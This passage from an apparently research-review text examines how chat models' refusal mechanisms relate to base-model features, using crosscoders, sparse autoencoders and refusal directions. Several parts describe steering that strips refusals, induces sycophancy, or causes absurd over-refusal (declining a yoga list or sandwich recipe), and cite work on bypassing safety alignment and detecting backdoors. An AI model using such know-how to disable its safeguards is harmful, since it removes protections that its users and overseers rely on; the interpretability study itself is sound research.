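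For two other latents, the researchers added up the divergence over whole replies. On prompts that ask the model to play a character, the top latent controlled role-play. Steering against it removed role-play from the chat model's replies, and steering towards it made the model comply with a bizarre request it would otherwise have refused. On questions with no settled answer, such as which religion is best, the top latent controlled expressions of uncertainty. Steering with it made the model sound uncertain even about questions with definite answers.

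The team did this work in a two-week sprint and calls the findings preliminary. The method identifies which changes affect a prediction, which helps when a feature has new triggers, since many of them may have no effect. It is less informative about where the direction came from. The "you" example shows that the base model's later layers respond to the direction but, like the steering experiments by Kassem and colleagues, it does not show whether the base model ever produces that direction unaided.

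So far, the evidence for preferring difference SAEs comes largely from a single pair of models, although *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares these SAEs with crosscoders on a planted backdoor.

### Dedicated Feature Crosscoders

Jiralerspong and Bricken call their design, which reserves latents for each model, a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. With a base section $I_B$, a chat section $I_C$ and a shared section $I_S$, it minimises

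$$\Big\lVert x^B - \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^B \Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert x^C - \sum_{i \in I_C \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^C \Big\rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where the last term revives latents that have stopped firing. A latent in the chat section also gets no input from the base model.

This restriction matters for the refusal feature. Ideally, a shared latent would fire on the 10 old tokens and a chat latent on the 20 new ones. But the chat latent's activation can't depend on whether the base model has the feature too. It can stay off on the old tokens only if other features in the chat model distinguish a request from a refusal. Otherwise it will fire on all 30, and the base section will need its own latent for the 10 old tokens. The inherited feature then has two latents, which may help explain the "mirror features" that Jiralerspong and Bricken found.

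The researchers designed the method mainly for models with different architectures, and their full comparisons are between such models. One pair was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. The dictionary had 131,072 latents, with 5% reserved for each model. Because the models divide text into tokens differently, the researchers matched identical stretches of text and used the activation at the end of each.

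To test whether the dictionary's shared section lines up the two models, the researchers took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic and translated it into Qwen's activations through the ten shared latents closest to it. Steering Qwen with the translated direction made it flatter the user too.

The researchers checked the exclusive sections with a separate tool, a linear map trained to translate one model's activations into the other's. They used it to translate an exclusive latent's direction, then steered each model with its own version. Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects were from 1 to 5, and the researchers subtracted this rating from 6 to get an exclusivity score. Latents from the exclusive sections clustered near the top score of 5. An ordinary crosscoder's most exclusive latents were split between high and low scores, and many scored 1, which means their effect transferred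 almost perfectly. For shared latents, the two designs had nearly identical scores. A high score is only indirect evidence of exclusivity, since an effect may also fail to transfer because the linear map is poor.

A second comparison, of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, found a difference the researchers had not known about. A latent in GPT-OSS-20B's section fires on text about copyright and on assistants declining to reproduce copyrighted work. Without steering, the model refused to write out the opening paragraph of the first *Harry Potter* book. With strong steering against the latent, it agreed to write something in the style of the book, and in another test it produced made-up lyrics to a Taylor Swift song. Suppressing the latent therefore removed the refusal without producing the protected text, and it made the answers much less coherent.

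Steering in the other direction made GPT-OSS-20B apply copyright where it was irrelevant. For example, it refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. With weaker steering, it discussed whether an explanation of photosynthesis might be copyrighted, but gave one anyway. The latent had an exclusivity score of 5, and steering DeepSeek's model with the translated direction had almost no effect.

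This latent controls a kind of refusal, but the comparison can't show whether fine-tuning created it. Neither model is derived from the other, so a feature that appears only in GPT-OSS-20B might come from OpenAI's fine-tuning or from the model's pretraining data. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026), a summary of the work for general readers, also states that the method does not determine where a feature comes from.

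Jiralerspong and Bricken also point out that when a latent is exclusive to one model, the other model may still represent the same concept, only without a matching direction. Both exclusive sections contained latents for attempts to bypass safety rules, violent crime and sexual content, and the two models refused such requests in similar ways. The researchers suspect that some of these latents reflect a failure to align the models, or that the models produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms. To find out whether the copyright latent is an older feature with new triggers, they would need to compare GPT-OSS-20B with its own base model, and mirror features are likely to be a problem again in that comparison.

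## Refusal in base models: what chat-tuning had to work with

Researchers can test without a dictionary whether a chat model inherited its refusals. They can give the base model harmful requests and see whether it refuses. They can also compute a refusal direction in one model and test whether it works in the other.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the template tokens between the instruction and the answer. For each layer $l$ and each of these positions $t$, they subtracted the harmless mean from the harmful one:

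$$r^{(l)}_t = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} x^{(l)}_{p,t} \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S} x^{(l)}_{p,t}$$

Here $H$ is the set of harmful instructions and $S$ is the set of harmless ones. From these candidate directions, the researchers kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing the model's other behaviour least. When they added this direction to the activations of Gemma 7B, the model refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

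The "refusal direction" is named for its effect, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it may represent something else, such as harm or danger. In a chat model, harmful instructions both mention harmful things and lead to refusals, so the difference between the means can't separate harm from refusal.

The same ambiguity affects their evidence about base models. They measured how closely the activations of four base models aligned with the directions found in the corresponding chat models. The similarity was high on harmful instructions and low on harmless ones, as in the chat models. They conclude that the direction already exists in the base model and that fine-tuning repurposes it. But a base model that merely recognised dangerous topics would give the same result, and they assumed that base models do not refuse harmful requests.

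### Base models that refuse

Base models already refuse some harmful requests before chat-tuning. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models: Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B. They wrote each request as the user's turn in a conversation and let the model continue with the assistant's answer. They counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a phrase like "I cannot". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Base and chat models both refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

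A base model can refuse a harmful request because it predicts how a text continues, and an assistant in a text will often turn down a request for help with a crime. The exact refusal rates mean little, because small edits to the prompt can change a base model's answers a lot.

Kissane and colleagues then used 32 pairs of instructions to compute a refusal direction in each base model and each chat model. Adding either direction to a base model's activations raised its refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%, but the model also started to refuse harmless requests.

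The base model's later layers had never received activations from the chat model. If fine-tuning had created the refusal direction from nothing, we would not expect those layers to turn it into a refusal. Two of the three base models also seem to use the direction on their own. Suppressing it made the Qwen and Gemma base models refuse far less, as it does in chat models, but this did not work on the LLaMA 1 base model. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism in Qwen and Gemma.

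LLaMA 1's base model refused about half of the harmful requests in short, blunt statements, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Steering with the base model's own direction often produced what the researchers call "incompetent refusals", which are responses saying that the model doesn't understand the request or can't help. Fine-tuning may have changed the mechanism more in LLaMA 1 than in the other models. But LLaMA 1 is also less capable and sometimes just repeated the instruction, which could account for some of the difference.

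### Chatbot text in the pretraining data

Readers of the post objected that recent base models were trained on much more than ordinary web text. Alibaba's report on Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, lists instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models among the pretraining data. Google filtered unsafe text out of the data for Gemma 2, which may have removed many examples of people complying with harmful requests and left the refusals. Any web text collected after November 2022 may also contain ChatGPT's answers. If these models learned to refuse from text written by chatbots, part of what we usually call chat-tuning had already happened during pretraining.

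LLaMA 1 partly counters this objection, because its web data predates ChatGPT and it still refused about half of the harmful requests. In a test reported in the discussion below the post, Pythia 12B, an older model whose training data is public, refused 13% of harmful requests. With Vicuna's system prompt, which describes a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though many of the refusals were incompetent. Without a matching figure for harmless requests, we can't tell whether Pythia recognised the harm or would have declined almost anything.

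Pretraining on ordinary text can therefore produce refusals. The objection still matters for the stronger claim that fine-tuning only reinforces a finished mechanism, because the two models that best support that claim are also the two most likely to have been trained on chatbot text or filtered data.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, tested OLMo 2 1B, which has a public checkpoint from each stage of training. The base model refused almost none of 60 harmful prompts, and Labunets found no direction that controlled refusal. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of the prompts and had such a direction, which changed little in later stages. Size is unlikely to explain the base model's results, since the Qwen model that refused was half as large. But a direction that controls refusal is hard to detect in a model that almost never refuses,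 so OLMo's base model may have had a weak one.

### From the base model to the chat model

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tried the reverse transfer. They computed the refusal direction in the base model and added it to the chat model's activations on harmless requests. Kissane and colleagues had used two of the same models. The table shows the share of harmless requests that each chat model refused.

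| Chat model | No steering | Its own direction | The base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 100% | 8% |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal directions in the base and chat models had a very low cosine similarity. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. Directions for some other concepts do transfer. For example, a direction for whether a statement is true worked about equally well in the base and chat models.

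The two studies conflict less than they appear to because their methods differ. Kissane and colleagues multiplied the direction by an adjustable strength, while Du and colleagues added it at its original length. If a base model separates harmful from harmless requests less sharply than a chat model does, its direction is shorter and adding it has less effect. In Llama, the selection procedure also yielded a different token position for the base model than for the chat model, which may account for part of the low cosine similarity.

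Another result for Llama makes it unlikely that fine-tuning discards the base model's direction. When Du and colleagues added the same base direction to a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose only training after pretraining was supervised fine-tuning, the model refused 85% of harmless requests. How well an inherited direction works therefore seems to depend on the later training.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared training methods more directly by fine-tuning three base models in three ways: on example answers, on answers preceded by reasoning about whether the request was safe, and on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those produced by the other methods. Training with reasoning produced the most distinctive direction. Nguyen and colleagues attribute these differences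 to the methods, but the preference training also used a different mix of prompts, which may explain some of the difference.

### Recognising harm and declining

Some of these results make more sense if recognising harm and declining requests are separate features. A chat model's refusal direction contains a lot of both, but a base model's may mostly be the difference between harmful and harmless topics, because the base model declines much less often.

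Several studies suggest that models learn most of their ability to recognize harmful requests during pretraining. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B learns a three-dimensional subspace for moral content during pretraining. Post-training rotates this subspace once, by about 40 degrees (a cosine of 0.77), and does not change it further. Refusal depends mainly on one dimension of the subspace, which represents harm. The causal test for this used 42 pairs of requests in one model, and refusal in Llama 3.1 8B seemed to depend on moral content more broadly. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that neurons involved in refusal already distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in Qwen3 base models.

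Chat models also represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues, who extracted a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a refusal direction at the template tokens after it. They showed that the two directions have separate effects, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it. According to *HARC* (2026), the two directions in Llama 3.1 8B differ most in the late layers.

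If this is right, chat-tuning started with two inherited parts and mainly had to strengthen the connection between them. The base models' refusals show that some connection already existed, though it was apparently very weak in OLMo 2 1B. This would count as reuse even if the direction researchers compute from the chat model looks quite different from the base model's.

### One refusal direction or several

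Refusal may involve several features. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 sets of prompts in three chat models. Some sets contained requests for hate speech or help with crimes, while others contained requests that the model can't fulfill or that left out necessary information. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles.

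Yet steering with any of the directions had a similar effect on how often the models refused, and it increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The directions differed mainly in the kind of refusal they produced. Steering with the direction for incomplete requests made the models briefly say they were confused, while the directions for harmful content led to moral objections or safety warnings. Joad and colleagues used SAEs to break the directions down and found a small core of latents shared by the different kinds of refusal, plus a long tail specific to particular styles and topics.

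The refusal rates are similar partly because the researchers looked for steering strengths at which the model refused at least 90% of harmful prompts. At rates that high, any directions that encourage refusal will be hard to tell apart. At lower strengths, the directions for non-safety refusals took effect a little more gradually. The shared core is better evidence for a common mechanism because it doesn't depend on steering strength.

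Other work also finds both common and distinct parts. *Minionese* describes Wollschläger and colleagues' finding that whole cones of directions, not just a single direction, can control refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) finds that refusals of harmful requests have a consistent direction across tasks, whereas the activations behind mistaken refusals of harmless requests overlap with those behind ordinary answers.

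The training data may partly explain why a single direction has so much influence. Labunets argues that refusals in safety datasets often start with the same few words, so training on them pushes the activations in similar directions. Training may also explain differences between kinds of refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) points out that developers often teach a model to admit ignorance and to refuse harmful requests at different stages and with different data. To remove this confound, the researchers taught their own models both behaviours using one protocol.

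If there are several refusal features, a chat model may have inherited some and not others. LLaMA 1's incompetent refusals resemble refusals of requests beyond a model's abilities, while Vicuna's moral explanations resemble refusals of harmful content. Results from the tied crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B also suggested that a chat model's refusals combine several kinds of refusal from the base model. But Joad and colleagues studied only chat models, so their results don't show whether the shared core comes from pretraining.

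### Dictionaries that never saw a refusal

*Base LLMs refuse too* also tests whether SAEs can find the refusal direction. The researchers trained two SAEs on activations from the Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat model, one using the Pile (a large collection of mostly web text, books and code) and the other using a million chatbot conversations. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens. The researchers put both datasets into Qwen's chat format, so any difference between the SAEs could not come from the template alone.

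They then computed the refusal direction twice, once from the model's real activations and once from the SAE's reconstructions. The SAE's constant term is the same for every prompt and cancels out, which leaves

$$\hat r = \sum_i \left( \bar f_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{harmless}} \right) d_i .$$

The reconstructed direction is a sum of decoder vectors, each weighted by how much more active its latent is on harmful requests. If the dictionary has no suitable latents, it can't reconstruct the direction.

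The SAE trained on chats reconstructed the refusal direction much better. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to outperform a single latent from the chat SAE. The chat SAE's most important latent fired on the template tokens at the end of a harmful request, just before a refusal. The Pile SAE's most important latent often fired at the end of an assistant's answer and had no obvious connection to refusal. Another Pile latent represented a broader concept, responding to words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". The researchers suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for an SAE of this size to learn a latent for them.

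They also trained two SAEs on the base model's activations, one using chats and one using the Pile. The base-model SAE trained on chats reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile did, so the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. The study covers one very small model and one SAE per condition, but the effect was large.

A concept can therefore seem new only because the dictionary's training data lacked examples of it. Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on a base model with web text and another on its chat version with conversations. Only the chat model's SAE will have a clear latent for harmful requests, so fine-tuning will seem to have created the feature. A crosscoder avoids this mistake by using the same text for both models. But if that text consists only of conversations, it may leave out the novels and customer-service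 transcripts in which the base model's feature for declining fired. The crosscoder would then be trained mostly on the new triggers, and it could still represent an inherited feature as a chat-only latent.

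## Base-model features that start to fire on harmful requests

Researchers can look for base-model latents that fire in new contexts after fine-tuning by running the base model's SAE on the chat version of the same model. This only works if the SAE still describes the chat model's activations reasonably well.

### Moving an SAE from base to chat

In July 2024, Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on the middle layers of several base models and tested them on the chat versions. They replaced the chat model's activations at that layer with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) gives their result for Mistral 7B: the base model's SAE preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat model itself.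 Scores on this scale tend to be high, because 0% is the performance when all of the layer's activations are set to zero, which severely damages the model. Still, the two SAEs were almost equally good, and Qwen 1.5 0.5B gave a similar result.

The SAE for Gemma 1 2B did not transfer. Fine-tuning had changed that model's weights by an unusually large amount. The SAEs that did transfer still failed on under 1% of tokens, which have extremely long activation vectors. Many of these are the special token that opens every text.

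Kissane and colleagues concluded that a base model and its chat version often have extremely similar activations. If so, the SAE transfers because it receives nearly the same input.

A course project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, supports this explanation with two other kinds of fine-tuning. Activations in a version of Mistral 7B tuned on mathematics had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the base model's, and the base SAE worked almost as well on them. For a version of Gemma 1 2B tuned for chat and then on Python code, the average was only 0.67, and the base SAE's reconstructions were much worse than guessing the mean activation.

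The project also compared individual latents on text like the SAE's training data. In Mistral, a latent's activations in the two models had an average correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.39 in Gemma. So Mistral's latents kept firing in nearly the same places, at least on ordinary text. An SAE can therefore transfer even if no feature has gained a new context.

### Feature drift

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that similar activations are only part of the explanation. In their view, fine-tuning causes feature drift, a change in when and how strongly the base model's features fire, but those features can still describe the chat model well.

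The study used six pairs of base and chat models: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. For each base model, TopK SAEs were trained at three depths, roughly 35%, 55% and 75% of the way through the network. Each SAE had 65,536 latents, with 100 active per token, and was trained on 2 billion tokens of web text.

The SAEs left about 5 percentage points more variance unexplained when the base models processed chat logs instead of web text. Switching to the chat models on the same logs added another 2–3 points, so most of the 7–8 point loss came from the change of text, not from fine-tuning. SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9 points better than the transferred ones, despite using only a quarter as many training tokens. The Qwen SAEs lost very little in any condition, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's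 pretraining data.

To test whether similarity could explain the transfer, they ran both models on 10 million tokens of web text and kept only the tokens where the models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up about 13% of tokens in the early and late layers and 17% in the middle ones. The activations were similar on the large majority of tokens, so similarity, the older explanation, may be enough to explain the transfer there.

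On the remaining tokens, they calculated two ratios. The Explained Ratio divides the base SAE's error on the chat activation by the distance between the two models' activations:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\lVert x^C - \hat{x}^C \rVert^2}{\lVert x^C - x^B \rVert^2}$$

Suppose the base activation is $(10, 0)$ and the chat activation is $(8, 6)$, with a cosine of 0.8 between them. Their squared distance is $2^2 + 6^2 = 40$. If the SAE reconstructs the chat activation as $(8, 2)$, its squared error is 16 and the ratio is $16/40 = 0.4$. A dictionary with no vertical direction could get no closer than $(8, 0)$, for a ratio of $36/40 = 0.9$. A low ratio therefore shows that the base dictionary can represent much of what fine-tuning changed, while a ratio just below 1 is little evidence of this.

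The base SAEs' error on the chat models was 30–70% as large as the entire difference between the base and chat models. The SAEs evidently capture part of what is specific to the chat models, but the remaining error could contain new features. Some of this error must be the ordinary kind that the SAEs also make on the base models, so the ratio doesn't measure how much of it could come from new features.

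The Intersection Ratio measures how far the same latents are active in both models. It divides the number of latents active in both by the number active in at least one:

$$\mathrm{IR} = \frac{|F^B \cap F^C|}{|F^B \cup F^C|}$$

If 100 latents are active in each model and 40 of them are the same, there are 160 different latents in total, so the ratio of shared latents to total latents is 0.25. The measured ratios ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active latents per model, the two models would share between 18 and 67.

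Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that a low Intersection Ratio could also mean the SAE represents the chat activations badly. They rule this out because the SAE loses so little accuracy overall when transferred. But that accuracy is averaged over all tokens in chat logs, while the Intersection Ratio is computed on web-text tokens selected because the models disagree on them. The Explained Ratio supports their conclusion better because it is computed on those same web-text tokens.

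More seriously, we don't know what Intersection Ratio to expect without drift. Activations that differ a lot will usually have different active latents, whatever made them differ. The ratio also counts a barely active latent as much as the strongest one, and with a TopK SAE a slight change can push a weak latent out of the top 100. And because the tokens come from web text, the ratios provide very little evidence about harmful requests in particular.

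### Small changes in activations, large changes in latents

Latents can change a great deal even where the activations hardly move. Ruhaan Chopra's *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* compares the two for the four fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 1B. These are the average cosines at layer 22 of 26 between the model before and after training, first for the raw activations and then for the SAE's latent activations:

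| Fine-tuned on | Raw activations | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

An invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose every activation has the same component of length 10, which the SAE's constant term covers, plus a smaller component that depends on the token. The activation is $(10, 2, 0)$ before fine-tuning and $(10, 0, 2)$ afterwards. The cosine between these vectors is 0.96, yet they share no active latents. Tsatsos declines to interpret raw cosines for the related reason that a few coordinates with very large values dominate them.

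If real activations are like this, a high cosine is poor evidence that fine-tuning did not change the features. Galichin and colleagues may also have missed some drift by looking only at tokens with a cosine below 0.9. On the other hand, latents may be too sensitive, so that any small change would switch some on or off. The 0.557 is hard to judge without knowing what a random change of the same size would do.

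Chopra started from an instruction-tuned model and used SAEs trained on it, so the results are about further fine-tuning of a chat model rather than chat-tuning of a base model.

Measured by the cosine between latents, refusal training had a larger effect at layer 22 (0.707) than at layer 7 (0.898), as the other kinds of training did. Chopra also concludes that refusal training affects earlier layers than other kinds of training, because 30 latents flipped between active and inactive at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. But these totals reflect only how many directions of change the analysis flagged as unusual, since it took ten latents for each of the three flagged at layer 7 and the one flagged at layer 22.

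Few of the flipped latents look like refusal features that gained new triggers. An automated system assigned only 2 of the 30 latents at layer 7, and none of the 10 at layer 22, to a category for safety and refusals. Most had labels related to reasoning, formatting, code or unrelated trivia. The list was short and the labels were automated, so this doesn't rule out a change in refusal features. Changes from fine-tuning can also be more concentrated. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on mathematics mainly shifted a small subset of latents.

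*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) reports what looks like strong evidence against the reuse of base-model features. The study fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on 10,000 instructions using LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. It then passed the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations, $x^C - x^B$, through SAEs made for the base model. At every layer tested, the SAEs' reconstruction error was larger than the difference itself, so returning zero would have been more accurate.

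But these SAEs were trained to reconstruct whole activations, which all share a large constant component. Their encoders account for that component, and their decoders add it back. Subtracting one activation from another removes it, so the SAE receives a kind of input it wasn't trained on. The error was worst at layer 5, where the differences were smallest and a wrongly added constant would matter most. The experiment doesn't show how well the base SAEs would have described the fine-tuned model's whole activations.

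Prasanth K also trained new SAEs on the differences. On average, the closest match for a new decoder vector among the base SAE's 16,384 had a cosine of only 0.07. In 3,584 dimensions, the best of 16,384 random matches would have a cosine of about 0.067, so most of the new vectors are about as close to the base dictionary as random ones would be. The study instead compares 0.07 with a value near 0, which is correct only for a single random pair. Fine-tuning may have used unfamiliar directions, but many of these vectors may also have stayed close to their random starting values.

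### Refusal latents in Gemma 2 2B

Galichin and colleagues make a more specific case for drift, using refusals in Gemma 2 2B. They reasoned that if fine-tuning had repurposed old features for refusing, the base SAE's latents that respond to harmful requests in the chat model should add up to something like the refusal direction, while those that respond to the same requests in the base model should not.

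They took activations from layer 15 at the last token before the answer. For each latent, they subtracted its mean activation on harmless requests from its mean on harmful ones, separately in each model. This gave two lists of latents, one chosen from the chat model's activations and one from the base model's. They then fitted the top $k$ latents from each list to the chat model's refusal direction $r$, allowing only weights that were zero or positive:

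$$\min_{w_i \ge 0} \Big\lVert r - \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, d_i \Big\rVert^2$$

Both fits use decoder vectors from the same dictionary and have the same target, so they differ only in which latents are available. The table shows the cosine between each fitted direction and $r$.

| Number of latents | Chosen from the chat model | Chosen from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
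| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Only 5 latents were in both the top 64 chosen from the chat model and the top 64 chosen from the base model. Adding the direction fitted from the chat model's latents to the chat model's activations made it refuse about half of 100 harmless requests, while adding the direction fitted from the base model's latents made it refuse fewer than 5%. Removing the directions also had a larger effect for the latents chosen from the chat model. The researchers conclude that refusal comes from changes in how existing features activate.

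This is one of the few studies to connect drifting latents to a behaviour, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Even with 64 latents, the normalised squared error is 0.74, which means the latents cannot reconstruct about three-quarters of the refusal direction, measured by squared length.

The chat model's list would also fit the refusal direction better than the base model's list even if fine-tuning had created that direction. A latent gets onto the chat model's list if it is more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones, which tends to happen when its encoder vector points partly along the refusal direction. So the method picks latents that overlap with that direction. The base model's list comes from the base model's activations, so there is no reason to expect it to fit the chat model's direction equally well.

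A cosine of 0.51 doesn't by itself show that refusal consists of old concepts, because a dictionary this large could do about as well by chance. Suppose all 65,536 decoder vectors were random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream. The 64 closest to an arbitrary direction would each have a cosine of only about 0.07 with it, but together they could rebuild it with a cosine of about 0.5. This comparison is strict, because it assumes that the selection finds the best latents. With only 8 latents, the real ones did better than random ones would (0.30 against about 0.22).

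The latents on the base model's list reached a cosine of 0.34 with the target, while 64 random latents would reach at most 0.17. The features that respond to harmful requests in the base model therefore seem to have something in common with refusal in the chat model, even though the researchers present them as the failed comparison.

The steering result has a similar problem. The direction with a cosine of 0.51 contains more of the refusal direction than the one with 0.34, so we would expect it to cause more refusals whatever its latents mean. A worse least-squares fit is also shorter. If the researchers added each direction at its fitted length, the first contributed about 26% of the refusal direction and the second about 12%. The experiment does show that the part of the refusal direction that base latents can express is enough to cause many refusals, which supports reuse.

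The researchers also gave the two models different text. They put the instruction in the chat model's usual template and read the activations at the template's last token. For the base model, they followed the instruction with a plain line break and read the activations there. Some latents may be on the chat model's list because of the template, which could partly explain the small overlap between the lists. The overlap is also an indirect measure of drift, because a latent that ranked 65th in the base model would be missing from its list even if it responded to harmful requests.

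A more convincing test would be to take the 64 latents from the chat model's list, measure them in the base model on the same tokens, and read the ordinary text on which they fire. If that text showed people declining things, the case for an inherited refusal feature would be much stronger. Galichin and colleagues don't report what the latents represent. They also studied only one model and one behaviour, and Nguyen and colleagues found that the refusal direction depends on the training method even with the same base model.

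### A new direction in an old vocabulary

A base SAE can only describe changes in terms of the base model's latents. Suppose fine-tuning creates a new direction for "this request breaks the rules", which has strength 20 in the chat model's activations on harmful requests. If ten old latents each have an encoder vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.2 to the new direction, each receives an extra input of 4, and some will switch on. A researcher would then see several old latents that fire on harmful requests only in the chat model, the same pattern that drift would produce.

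Good reconstruction doesn't rule this out, as a later study by much of the same team shows. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features. TopK, the kind used in the drift study, recovered 43%, mostly the common ones.

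SAEs trained on real activations, but with each decoder vector forced to stay close to a random starting direction, explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for SAEs trained normally. They also did about as well as normal SAEs on a test of editing the model's behaviour. SAEs can evidently reconstruct activations from directions that have little to do with the model's own features. So when a base model's SAE reconstructs a chat model's activations, we can't assume that the chat model is using the features the latents are named after.

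### An unsuccessful attempt on the same pair

When Dumas and colleagues failed to interpret the seemingly chat-specific latents of a base-model SAE on Gemma 2 2B, they suggested five possible reasons:

- Template tokens may have distorted the latents' activity.
- It may be necessary to keep only latents that affect the behaviour of interest, as OpenAI did when it used a similar method.
- Base and chat models may simply differ too much.
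- The SAE may have been too small or had too little training.
- They had trained it on a mixture of web text and chats, whereas OpenAI had used pretraining text alone.

Galichin and colleagues avoided two of these problems. Their SAE was trained only on web text, and comparing harmful with harmless requests cancels out any effect the template has equally on both. The comparison also limited them to latents connected with one behaviour, which may have partly served the same purpose as OpenAI's filter.

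The two results are still compatible, because Galichin and colleagues never tried to interpret individual latents. A sum of 64 latents can cause refusals even if none of them has a clear meaning. We would also expect uninterpretable latents if new directions overlapped slightly with many old ones. The crosscoder results of Minder and colleagues also suggest a new direction, since they found an interpretable chat-only latent for harmful instructions on this pair of models, though it may only represent an old feature's new triggers.

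Dumas and colleagues also found a sign of reuse in an experiment that needed no dictionary. They replaced the layers of the Gemma 2 2B base model one after another with those of the chat model and asked each hybrid who had trained it. The early hybrids answered that they were ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. Later hybrids identified themselves as Gemma, made by Google, but only after the replacement had passed layers 20–25. The researchers presume that the chat model's layers represented being a chatbot, and that the base model's remaining layers associated this with ChatGPT because of their training data. If so, fine-tuning produced a signal that the base model's later layers could already use.

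### Harmful requests in the base model

The case for drift also depends on what the base model already does with a harmful request. Tsatsos tested this with linear probes, classifiers that compute a weighted sum of a model's activations. Tsatsos trained a probe on each of four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, then applied each probe unchanged to that model's chat version. The prompts were 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that use the same alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

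On the base models, the probes scored a random unsafe prompt higher than a random safe one 88–93% of the time. On the chat models, this rate ranged from 0.6 percentage points lower to 2.7 points higher, although the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17–34 degrees. The base and chat models received the same plain text without a template, so differences in format can't explain the result. But the probes partly detect how dangerous a request sounds. On a second set of prompts, they flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Tsatsos also didn't test whether the models use this information.

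The base models' way of distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones therefore largely survives chat-tuning. Some of the latents that respond to harmful requests in a chat model probably have the same kind of trigger as before, though they may now fire at different token positions. Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens of the request, while Galichin and colleagues took theirs from the template token just before the answer. A latent for weapons that used to fire only on the request and now also fires on the template would appear on the chat model's list just as readily as a latent for declining that has started to fire before the refusal.

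## Unfamiliar names and harmful requests: tracing which features feed a refusal

A latent that fires on harmful requests in a chat model may have no influence on whether the model refuses. Researchers have to trace refusals back to their causes to find the latents that contribute to them. One of the clearest cases involves unfamiliar names rather than harmful requests. Chat models often decline questions about people or films they have no information on, and a base model already distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

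### Familiar and unfamiliar names in Gemma 2

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, took the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had Gemma 2 2B and 9B complete facts about each one. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest.

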